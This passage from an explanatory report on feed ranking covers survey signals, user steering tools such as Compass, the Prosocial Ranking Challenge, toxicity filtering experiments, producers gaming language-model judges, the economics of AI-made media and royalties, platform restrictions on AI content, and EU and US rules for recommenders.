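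Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions in 18 countries. For each, they tested whether adding people's answers to a model based on their behavior better predicted whether they would come back the next day.

| Question added to the model | Answers collected | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |
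| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. But people can expect to return without wanting to. In the two-system model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user who can't resist a feed could honestly answer "very likely." Asking whether a video was worth the time comes closer to measuring a considered judgment, but a platform that chose survey questions by how well they predicted return visits would drop that one.

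The question about interests didn't predict return visits either, although Meta reports that ranking by it improved retention. Both results can be true, because one answer about one video may barely help predict whether someone returns the next day, but slightly better choices throughout a feed add up.

A platform that ranks posts by users' survey answers could also choose a question because its answers support a decision the platform already wants to make. Several platforms at the workshop had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same method could be used to find an innocuous question whose answers would justify a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures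 of misinformation.

### Effects on long-term use

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking keeps people on a platform. Meta has since provided some, but only over short periods. For 14 days, Bakhshi and colleagues ranked content partly by how they predicted users would answer a question about returning. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, or about three extra sessions in 10,000, and taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6 percent. (The paper labels the figures as both percentages and percentage points, but only percentages make sense for a number of sessions.) Bakhshi and colleagues say their results don't establish longer-run benefits.

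Platforms have run longer tests of quality ratings, which score an item the same way for every viewer. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook instead removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users, which mostly brought back clickbait and pages full of ads. These users saw about 0.4 percent more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users.

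In both cases, the worse feed would have looked better in a test of one or two weeks. This fits the prediction that people take time to quit a feed that keeps them too long. But the companies chose which results to describe, and the Facebook figures come from leaked documents and a journalist's book, so there may be other long tests in which quality ratings didn't help.

### Buttons, ratings and settings

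Recommenders can score posts on signals other than engagement, such as surveys and quality ratings, though each kind of signal has gaps. Pinterest uses such signals because ranking purely by engagement can promote clickbait or harmful posts, according to Social Media Today.

| Signal | Coverage | Main source of bias | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey after viewing | A small random sample; a model predicts the rest | Wording, and who bothers to answer | Interrupting users |
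| "Not interested," mute or report | Few users, on few items | Frequent users and organized groups | Very little |
| Quality rating | Potentially every item | The standards of whoever defines quality | Paying raters or running a model |
| Settings | Usually a few percent of users | The default, and who looks for the setting | Users' time |
| Written instructions | People willing to write them | Vague requests and misreadings by the model | Users' time and running a model |

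People rarely use negative buttons, but the data is useful. On Facebook, people used negative reactions only about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. Still, when the company used predicted dislikes in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 percent and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent. Groups can misuse these buttons by coordinating to report an opponent's posts, so some platforms cap the effect of reports or give less weight to users with a record of false ones. A random survey is harder to manipulate because users can't choose which posts they are asked about.

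A platform can rate the quality of a new item before anyone has seen it. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. But a single score for everyone ignores differences in taste, and someone has to decide what counts as quality.

Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users use controls other than following accounts. Between 1 and 10 percent of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed in 2022. The default can matter more than people's preferences. Meta found that 0.72 percent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 percent left the number hidden when that was the default. At least a third of people therefore seem to accept whichever version they get. One platform used reminders and more visible buttons to increase the use of its controls as much as tenfold.

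### Feeds steered in the user's own words

A feedback button doesn't record why a user wants to see more or less of something. On Meta's Reels, for example, users can tap Show Less, which temporarily lowers a video's ranking score, according to Social Media Today. The system still has to infer whether the user disliked the topic, the creator or the music.

With a language model, users can explain what they want in a sentence. Workshop participants liked the idea but doubted that people who rarely tap a button would write to an assistant. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tried to reduce that effort with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. It works as follows:

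1. The user names a topic, such as "history facts," and chooses See More or Avoid. A language model expands the topic into a list of relevant kinds of video.
2. YouTube loads videos before the user reaches them. A second model describes each one from its title, other published details and three thumbnails, and Compass compares the description with the user's topics.
3. If the match is uncertain, Compass asks the user about the video and updates the topic. It also suggests new topics based on what the user watches and dislikes.
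4. If fewer than 6 percent of the videos from the past 48 hours match a See More topic, Compass searches for matching videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube recommends more of them. If that isn't enough, it inserts matching videos itself. It removes videos that match an Avoid topic.

Fifteen people, mainly aged 18 to 24 and recruited through personal contacts, took part for 10 days, each doing up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used Compass. The other seven could also write topics, but had to update them and restart the steering themselves on a separate page.

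| | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing topics, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos that matched a See More topic | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The seven people with the manual version made one change in total, and one person forgot the system existed. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds, but they didn't rate their time as significantly better spent. The amount of content they saw from topics they wanted to avoid, which included AI-generated videos, also didn't differ significantly.

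Both groups could write instructions, so the experiment shows the value of reminders and automatic steering, not whether written instructions work better than buttons. Part of the difference in matching videos also comes from the design, since Compass inserted 107 of them directly. The participants were few, received $80 each, and agreed not to use their usual YouTube account outside the sessions, so the results can't show how many ordinary users would keep such a tool switched on.

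Compass also steers YouTube's recommendations by liking videos automatically. This helps the account's owner, but the likes also become data about the videos. If millions of people used such tools, YouTube would have to distinguish these likes from those of fraudsters' bots, or give users a direct way to say what they want.

### Ranking for people who disagree

Surveys and written instructions help a platform give each person what they want. A platform can also rank for goals that concern how people affect one another, such as reducing hostility between political parties. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turned social scientists' measures of antidemocratic attitudes into ranking objectives.

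Bridging-based ranking favors items that get approval from people who usually disagree. A simple method is to score a post by its approval in the group that likes it less. Suppose Democrats give one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans give it 1, while both groups give another post 3. Both posts average 3, but their bridging scores are 1 and 3, so the second post ranks higher.

X uses a version of this idea for Community Notes, which are short corrections and explanations that users add to posts. It favors notes that people with opposing views rate as helpful. In a 2020 internal study, Facebook found that comments that drew engagement from people with different political views tended to be much higher in quality than those that appealed to one side.

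Real approval from both sides takes time to collect and isn't available for new posts. Experimenters therefore often have a model predict it, or look for traits in the text, such as curiosity and compassion, that researchers associate with it.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of such rankings is a competition whose results appear in a paper by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The organizers invited researchers to propose new rankings, selected three proposals with the help of expert judges and added two of their own:

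- **Uprank Bridging** reordered posts and comments to favor traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of a feed with posts that went against political stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
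- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news sources with varied politics, up to 15 percent of the feed.

A browser extension applied these rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rankings or to a control group that kept each platform's own ranking. The main outcome was an index of affective polarization, meaning how much more people like their own party than the other one. The index combined how warmly people felt toward each party with how comfortable they were having friends in each.

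In the table, polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result (p < 0.05).

| Ranking | Polarization | Experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
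| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Reported for all five | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The fall in polarization was small. A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. On a 100-degree scale of warmth, people initially rated their own party about 40 degrees above the other. The rankings narrowed this gap by about 1.5 degrees, or less than 5 percent, though this part of the index wasn't significant by itself. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in the US has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the change would reverse two and a half years of growth.

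People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms in a survey that asked whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. News can be depressing and posts that contradict a person's views can be unpleasant, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts that people may have valued. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, says another possible reason is that nobody had tested the rankings with users beforehand.

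The evidence for worse experiences is stronger than the evidence for lower polarization. The researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes, and with that many tests, one may look significant by chance. The decline in experience would still be significant after a strict correction for ten tests, but the fall in polarization wouldn't. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Even the people who got extra news didn't score better on the news questions.

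The overall figures for time are about 7 percent less use of Facebook, 11 percent less of Reddit and 11 percent more of X. However, they seem to describe only the two Uprank Bridging rankings. They match the paper's separate estimates for those two almost exactly, while a simple average of all five rankings would give an increase of 0.13 minutes on X instead of 0.32. This is probably because the other three rankings started about a month later. The statistical model compares people at the same stage on the same date, so those three may have had no control group in this part of the analysis.

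Use of X rose under four of the five rankings, significantly under two, and fell under Diverse Approval. X's own ranking therefore may not have been the best even for keeping people on X. But the extension worked only in desktop browsers, where participants spent about three minutes a day on X. The researchers also don't know why the platforms differed.

Diverse Approval came closest to bridging in the strict sense, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. It relied on a language model's guesses about what Republicans and Democrats would like, and the team hadn't systematically checked those guesses against real people. The result is therefore weak evidence about rankings that use real approval from both sides.

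### Lowering hostile posts and hiding them

A shorter experiment on X targeted hostile political posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) followed 1,256 people for 10 days in the summer of 2024 and changed their feeds only in the last seven. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party or support for political violence. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile.

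Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. In one experiment, the researchers moved them far down the feed for half of the participants, who then felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group did. In the other, the researchers added hostile posts, and participants felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both results are barely statistically significant, but they are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused the changes. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad while scrolling, but not in a survey after the experiment.

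These results measure only warmth toward the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is a change in the gap between warmth toward one party and warmth toward the other. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarization from chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts or fewer like-minded sources. Those changes affected hostile posts only indirectly, which may explain why the earlier results differ.

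Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 percent of what they saw, about a sixth less than the 4.96 percent in the control group. The experiment was too small to show whether this difference was due to chance, and platforms care about much smaller differences.

Hiding hostile posts altogether may harm users' mental health. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. For some of them, a browser extension hid every post and comment with a toxicity score above 0.33. After six weeks, their symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse than in the control group, and the share with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard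 deviations. Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from those around them. A rude post by a friend still shows what the friend is doing and cares about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users rather than big accounts. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics more than personal ties.

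The cutoff of 0.33 may be part of the reason. The score is the predicted share of people who would call a text toxic, so this cutoff hides some posts that two out of three people would find acceptable. A higher cutoff would remove fewer ordinary arguments.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives some reason to doubt that lowering toxic posts is as harmful as hiding them. The ranking that lowered them had almost no effect on well-being after several months, and the margin of error rules out a decline of 0.15 standard deviations or more. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questionnaires, but people could still find lowered posts by scrolling, which they couldn't do with hidden posts.

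### When AI writes the posts and judges them

Until recently, a platform that wanted to rank posts by compassion or reasoning had to pay people to label posts and train a separate model for each trait. A language model can now score posts for a new trait using only a written description. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranking algorithms had to process each batch of posts within half a second, and did so more than 95 percent of the time.

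Inexpensive judgments from a language model help a platform handle large numbers of new items. In the earlier example, a platform had 5 million test showings for 100,000 uploads, of which 2,500 were good, so each upload got 50 showings. Suppose a language model screens the uploads first and passes 80 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the rest. That leaves 31,250 uploads with 160 showings each, enough for a much more reliable test. However, the screening also removes 500 good items before anyone sees them.

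But producers have language models too. Suppose a platform's judge scores each post, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the posts' real worth to readers. Scores and worth both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A producer generates many drafts, scores them with a similar judge and uploads only the one with the highest score.

| Drafts per upload | Score of the best draft | Its expected worth |
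|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Readers benefit because the chosen draft is better than a typical one, but its score overstates how good it is. A person who writes a single post with a worth of 2.5, far better than the producer's best draft, can expect a score of only 1.25 and has about a 1 percent chance of outscoring the chosen draft. Ranking by the judge's score therefore rewards producing more drafts. Readers would be worse off if the features that raised the score made posts worse, as invented details did in the experiment with generators trained on audience response.

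Judges can be easy to fool in ways their designers don't expect. Stray and colleagues dropped a measure of "nuance" because it turned out to measure mostly the length of a comment. If a platform had used it, producers could have raised their scores by writing more. The team also published the full instructions that its language model used to recognize posts that challenge stereotypes. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders check a ranking, but it also makes the ranking easier to game, because anyone can test drafts against the instructions.

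The Prosocial Ranking Challenge couldn't test any of this, because its participants were too small a part of each platform's audience to give producers a reason to adapt. Stray and colleagues expect a full rollout to have larger effects, since journalists and politicians would write more constructively to reach people. Some might, but others could use AI to add a sympathetic opening to the same attack. Members of the team are building similar rankings for Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose among feeds. Their work may provide the first evidence on how producers respond.

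Signals that come from real people are harder to exploit. Under real bridging, a producer needs approval from actual users who disagree with each other, or many fake accounts with believable histories on each side. Random surveys are even harder to exploit because the platform chooses whom to ask. But most items will never appear in a survey, and Meta's model predicts the missing answers partly from predicted engagement. A producer who finds a trick that raises predicted engagement could therefore also raise the predicted survey answer, until enough real answers correct it.

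### Whose preferences count

A user's wishes and a social goal can conflict. In the Twitter audit, ranking by users' stated preferences removed many posts by their political opponents. If a score includes both the user's wishes and bridging, the order of posts depends on how the two are weighted, as it did with videos A and B. An experiment can measure the effects of each weighting, but it can't determine how much of one person's enjoyment to give up for better relations between groups.

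Posts affect people who never asked to see them, which is one argument for giving social goals some weight. Other research links online hate speech to violence against minorities, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues don't conclude from their results that platforms should stop moderating. A platform also can't avoid the choice by leaving its ranking alone, since engagement ranking already favors some kinds of politics over others. And few people change their settings, so letting each user set the goals would leave most feeds on the default.

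The case for overriding users is weaker when the benefit to others is uncertain. The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed how people felt about the parties but not their support for political violence, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between such feelings and support for violence. Participants had agreed to join an experiment, but a platform that applied the same rankings to everyone would be trying to change political feelings without asking. People who regard the other party as a real threat may not want to feel warmer toward it.

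Some designs reduce the conflict. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labeling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the two rankings that only reordered the posts already in people's feeds didn't make their experiences significantly worse, and one of them reduced polarization about as much as Add News did.

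## What platforms gain, what they restrict and what the law requires

Whether a platform adopts a better ranking depends partly on what it earns from it. To the platform, showing an item is worth:

value of a showing = revenue − payment to the producer + effect on future visits

Engagement usually raises revenue. But two equally engaging items can be worth different amounts to a platform if it has to pay only one of the producers.

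### When a cheaper item ranks higher

Suppose a platform pays creators half of the ad revenue from their videos. A human-made video brings in 1 cent per showing. The platform's own AI-made video holds attention for less time and brings in 0.75 cents per showing, but the platform keeps all of it. The platform earns 20 cents from each visit, and every 100 showings of the AI-made video lead to two fewer future visits.

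| Cents per showing | Human-made video | AI-made video |
|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Payment to the creator | −0.50 | 0 |
| Margin today | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Effect on future visits | 0 | −0.40 |
| Total value | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The human-made video ranks first by engagement, but the AI-made one ranks first by today's margin. If the ranking also counts future visits, the human-made video is first again. The two are worth the same if the platform loses one future visit for every 80 times it shows the AI-made video.

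An effect that small is hard to measure. In Facebook's test of quality ratings, the drop in activity showed up only in the two-year results. A platform that ignores effects it can't measure would pick the AI-made video.

The AI-made video gives the platform a higher margin because the platform pays nothing for it. The use of AI does not by itself raise the margin. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a platform that keeps the same fraction of revenue from every item, whether or not the creator used AI. Such a platform makes more from whichever item earns more revenue. Social networks pay nothing to most people who post, so AI-made posts have no cost advantage over theirs.

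Generating a video also costs money. If the platform spends 50 cents on it, the extra margin of 0.25 cents per showing covers that cost only after 200 showings. At these prices, a video made for a single viewer would never earn back its cost.

### How AI plays dilute royalties

An ad-funded feed earns more when people watch more. A subscription service collects the same monthly fee however many songs a subscriber plays, so extra listening helps the service only if it makes the subscriber more likely to renew. Some companies have both kinds of customer. Of Spotify's 761 million users, 293 million subscribe, and most of the rest hear ads.

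The usual method of dividing a royalty pool by plays is called pro rata:

artist's pay = pool × artist's plays / all plays

Suppose the $1 million pool from the example of bot plays covers 250 million plays of human-made songs, including 1 million plays of one musician's songs. If AI-made songs then get 10 million plays, these might be extra, such as background music in a room that used to be silent, or they might replace plays of human-made songs.

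| | Musician's plays | Musician's pay |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-made songs | 1,000,000 | $4,000 |
| AI plays come on top of human ones | 1,000,000 | $3,846 |
| AI plays replace human ones evenly | 960,000 | $3,840 |
| Service leaves AI plays out of the count | 1,000,000 or 960,000 | $4,000 |

The musician loses about 4 percent even if every fan keeps listening as before, because the same money now covers more plays. Any new subscribers attracted by AI-made songs would have to increase the pool by 4 percent to make up for the 10 million extra plays.

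Leaving AI plays out of the count restores the musician's pay in both cases. But if the service counts those plays and keeps their share, the musician still loses just as much and the service gains about $40,000, which would give it a reason to recommend AI-made songs. A rule against paying for AI music therefore protects musicians only if the money goes back into the pool.

AI-made tracks probably still earn modest sums from streaming, though the sums could become large. Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, according to its *From $11B in 2025 Payouts to What We're Building for Artists* (2026). If AI-made tracks had the same share of genuine listening on Spotify as estimated for Deezer (0.15 to 0.45 percent), they would collect about $17 million to $50 million a year. Spotify has warned that spam can dilute the pool if nobody stops it, according to Music Week's *Spotify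 cleans up AI slop with more protections for real artists*.

### Why a service might favor cheap songs

A service that pays out a fixed share of its revenue saves nothing by recommending one song instead of another. It saves money only if some songs cost it less, perhaps because it owns them, bought them for a flat fee or negotiated a discount. *Streaming platforms and recommendation bias* (2017) gives the profit from one subscriber when there are two kinds of content, A and B:

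margin = F − a × r_A − (1 − a) × r_B

F is the subscription fee, *a* is the share of listening that goes to A, and the r's are what the service would pay if the subscriber listened only to A or only to B. Suppose the fee is $10 a month, A costs $6 and B costs $11. A subscriber who spends 30 percent of their time on A leaves a margin of $0.50. If recommendations raise that to 60 percent, the margin is $2. The service loses $1 a month on someone who listens only to B, so it would gain if bad recommendations drove that person away.

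In this model, the service biases its recommendations only if the difference in royalties is large enough relative to how much listeners dislike a mix that doesn't suit them. The incentive also depends on the service's contracts. Netflix licenses titles from other companies for fixed fees, so one more viewing costs it nothing.

In Spotify's Discovery Mode, artists and labels choose songs to promote, and Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams. In *Dance to My Tune!*, Gambato and Sandrini (2025) model a service of this kind with two competing labels. Listeners can choose songs themselves, which takes effort, or let the service choose. If the recommendations stray too far from their taste, listeners choose more songs themselves and won't pay as much for the subscription, which limits how far the service can depart from their taste.

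A label may have to offer a discount just to keep the exposure it already has. Suppose label A costs the service 0.40 cents per stream and label B costs 0.50, so the service favors A. If B offers a discount that brings its price down to 0.35 cents, A has to go below 0.35 to stay ahead. A then keeps its advantage but earns less per stream. In the model, Discovery Mode always makes listeners spend more effort correcting their recommendations. The model assumes a single service that knows everyone's taste, so competition from other services might limit the bias further.

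Gambato and Sandrini also find that when a major label signs artists away from smaller ones, listeners become more sensitive to bias, so the service biases its recommendations less. This gives major labels one more reason to expand, which could concentrate the market.

The owner of an AI-made catalog could afford a deeper discount than a band that has to pay for a studio. If a service accepted such offers without limits, AI-made music could gain exposure by charging the service less, even though listeners pay the same fee whatever they play.

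### Evidence that cost affects ranking

The most direct evidence that money can affect recommendations is Spotify's own explanation of how it makes them, last updated in March 2026. Spotify says that in some cases the cost of content, or whether Spotify can make money from it, "may influence our recommendations". Discovery Mode makes a song more likely to appear in personalized listening sessions, but not in playlists that editors compile. Spotify says it recommends only songs that listeners will probably enjoy. The page doesn't specify how much weight cost is given.

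Aguiar (2025) found that independent labels' share of new-music promotion on Spotify's playlists rose from 38 to 55 percent between 2017 and 2020. Placement on these playlists greatly increased streams. Spotify's playlists promoted new independent songs more than their later success justified, at least compared with playlists run by the major labels. Spotify may have wanted to depend less on the majors, which would help it negotiate royalties. Its editors may also have wanted to try more unknown artists, some of whom were bound to fail.

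The journalist Liz Pelly has made a more serious allegation in *Harper's*, according to MIDiA Research's *Background music is a short-term win for DSPs*. She wrote that many of Spotify's mood playlists contain stock music by pseudonymous artists who work for a flat fee. Spotify issued a statement in response. If she is right, the practice closely fits the incentive, since people who play music in the background are less likely to notice a substitution.

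None of this evidence is about AI-made music, and X's published formula has no term for what a post costs the platform. Several music services also keep AI-made tracks out of their recommendations, which suggests that cheap supply is not their only concern.

### AI video feeds and creation tools

Platforms have also promoted AI-made content openly. Meta built Vibes, a feed of only AI-made clips, into its Meta AI app. In February 2026 it began testing Vibes as a separate app, first in Brazil and Mexico, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI's Sora* (2026). Social Media Today reported that Meta cited "strong early traction," which doesn't specify how many people watched or for how long. In July Meta announced its own video generator in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*.

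OpenAI launched its Sora app in September 2025 to compete for the attention, and possibly the ad money, that short videos attract on TikTok and YouTube, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The company announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives April 26 as the last day for the app and website, and September 24 for the interface that let other developers use the model.

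Sora's closure is weak evidence that people dislike AI-made video. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app was using a lot of computing power, which OpenAI wanted for business products. The closure does show that generation costs matter, even for a company that makes its own model. A platform that lets outside producers pay for generation avoids those costs.

YouTube instead added Google's video generator Veo to Shorts in 2025, so AI-made clips compete in the same feed as filmed ones. An all-AI feed attracts people who want AI-made video, so its popularity is weak evidence of how such video would do in a mixed feed.

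Under licensing deals with Universal Music Group and the publisher Kobalt, Spotify is developing a paid add-on that lets subscribers use AI to make covers and remixes of songs by artists who agree to take part. Spotify will share the income with those artists and songwriters. This would give the company revenue from AI that doesn't depend on replacing songs in playlists, although people might still listen to remixes instead of other music.

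Sharing AI revenue with creators may not protect creators in general. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform whose AI sometimes earns money only if two creators both supply their work as training data. A share of the revenue gives both a reason to supply it, and the resulting AI can then compete with human-made work.

### Limits on AI-made content

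Most large platforms now restrict AI-made content in some way, but their rules affect different things. The entries for social platforms come from a list in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026), and those for Apple Music and Amazon Music come from *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026).

| Platform | Rule | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Leaves detected AI-made tracks out of recommendations and labels them | Ranking, labels |
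| Deezer, planned for the end of 2026 | Setting that removes AI-made music from search | User choice |
| Spotify | Stops recommending tracks its spam filter flags | Ranking |
| Spotify | Labels AI-generated artist identities and leaves them out of recommendations by default | Ranking, labels |
| Tidal | Labels wholly AI-made tracks and pays no royalties on them | Labels, pay |
| YouTube | Limits earnings from AI-made copies of other people's content | Pay |
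| X | Limits earnings from AI-made deepfakes | Pay |
| Snapchat | Doesn't recommend wholly AI-made videos in Spotlight, its video feed | Ranking |
| TikTok | Labels more AI-made content and teaches users about it | Labels |
| Pinterest | Lets users reduce AI-made content in their feeds | User choice |
| LinkedIn | Lets users report low-quality AI-made comments | User choice |
| Apple Music, Amazon Music | Require tags and proof of consent for training data before tracks enter the catalog | Labels, entry |

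Ranking changes affect every user automatically, and they take away the early listeners an item needs to become popular. Payment rules don't change the ranking, but they give producers less reason to upload. They work best against people who upload for money and hardly at all against people who want political influence.

Spotify's "AI Persona" badge concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. Spotify looks for photorealistic AI-generated identities, starting with profiles that have reached a certain audience. Wholly AI-made songs on a profile with a cartoon picture might therefore escape the badge. Fraudsters who spread their plays over many profiles may also stay below the audience threshold, though Spotify's spam filter might still catch them. A human composer with an AI-generated face could lose recommendations, although listeners who follow an AI Persona can still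 get its music in theirs.

According to Houghton, Spotify's spam filter looks at how often people skip a track and whether they flag it, and Spotify kept more than 50 million tracks out of recommendations between January and October 2026. These signals can also catch unpopular music made by people, so the figure isn't a count of AI-made tracks.

The often-quoted figure of 75 million deleted tracks is also unclear. Paul (2026) reported it in October 2026 in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'*, but Spotify had given the same number for the 12 months before September 2025 in *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION*, where it described the tracks only as "spammy." The later reports may be repeating the old figure.

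Tidal's rule comes closest to the last row of the royalty table, though its effect on musicians depends on whether Tidal leaves the unpaid plays out of the count. Tidal also blocks uploads it considers wholly AI-made from earning money directly from fans. It acknowledges a debate over whether music from properly licensed AI models should earn royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. Deezer has not gone that far: Wendel writes that it withholds royalties on fraudulent streams of any kind, but would need to consider carefully before removing AI-made music or ending payment for it.

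There is little evidence about the effects of these rules. Deezer excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026, but that number measures detection, not changes in listening. A better test would lift the exclusion for a random group of listeners and compare what they played, how much they enjoyed it and whether they kept subscribing. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a small AI share is due to the rule or could be due to listeners' own taste. Viewers' taste seems to be why AI-made videos were shown less often on the Chinese platform that Shi and colleagues studied.

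Deezer's planned setting will allow a comparison between what listeners say they want and what they choose. In a 2025 survey for the company, 45 percent of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-made music. Only a few percent of users switch on most controls on social platforms. If the same happens with Deezer's filter, that could mean listeners care less than they said or that they never found the setting.

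### What EU law requires of recommenders

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms explain and manage their rankings, but it doesn't prescribe an objective. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small firms, to state the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, including the most significant criteria and why some matter more than others. Platforms don't have to publish numerical weights, though X has done so. Without them, readers of Spotify's statement about cost, for example, can learn that cost may count but can't work out how many songs it moves.

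Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling roughly means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behavior. A chronological feed of followed accounts can meet this requirement, but so can a list of the most popular videos in a country.

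The second option could concentrate attention further, because everyone would see much the same list, as in the sorted worlds of Music Lab. A rule meant to give users more control could therefore help existing hits, but only among the people who choose that feed. The default also matters. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Facebook and Instagram users choose a feed without profiling and to keep that choice when they reopen the app.

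Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act come closest to regulating the ranking objective. The largest platforms must assess at least once a year whether their systems create serious risks to elections, public health, children, and the freedom and pluralism of the media, among other things. They must then reduce those risks, and the Act lists changes to recommenders as one way to do it. The Act doesn't list concentrated attention as a risk, so a regulator would have to argue that it harms something the Act does list, most plausibly media pluralism. The maximum fine is 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

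The European Commission has started to use these powers against engagement-driven design. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalized recommendations broke the Act because they were addictive. Preliminary findings give a company the chance to reply and don't establish a violation.

### Labeling duties in the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Businesses and others who publish deepfakes, meaning realistic but false images, audio or video of real people, places or events, must disclose that AI made or altered them. For obviously artistic or satirical work, a less intrusive notice is enough. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial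 responsibility.

The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving generators on the market before that date until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. The deadline for those generators depends on the final text of the amendment.

The visible labels would miss much of the content described so far, because a song by an invented singer or a romance novel with AI text usually isn't a deepfake. The machine-readable marks cover far more and could help recommenders most, because a platform could read them instead of guessing from style whether AI made an item. But people can remove some marks, and Article 50 doesn't require a platform to rank marked items lower.

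### US state laws on feeds for minors

California and New York each passed a law in 2024 that restricts what they call addictive feeds for people under 18. Platforms need a parent's consent before they show a minor a feed based on data about that user or their device, but they can show posts from accounts the minor follows without it. Like Article 38 in the EU, these laws restrict the data a ranking uses, so a feed that shows every teenager the same popular AI-made videos could still be legal.

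In September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed most of California's law to stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok have since brought their own challenges. The law at first applied only to users a platform knew to be minors. A duty to check ages is due to begin in January 2027. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules. A draft of those rules came out in September 2025.

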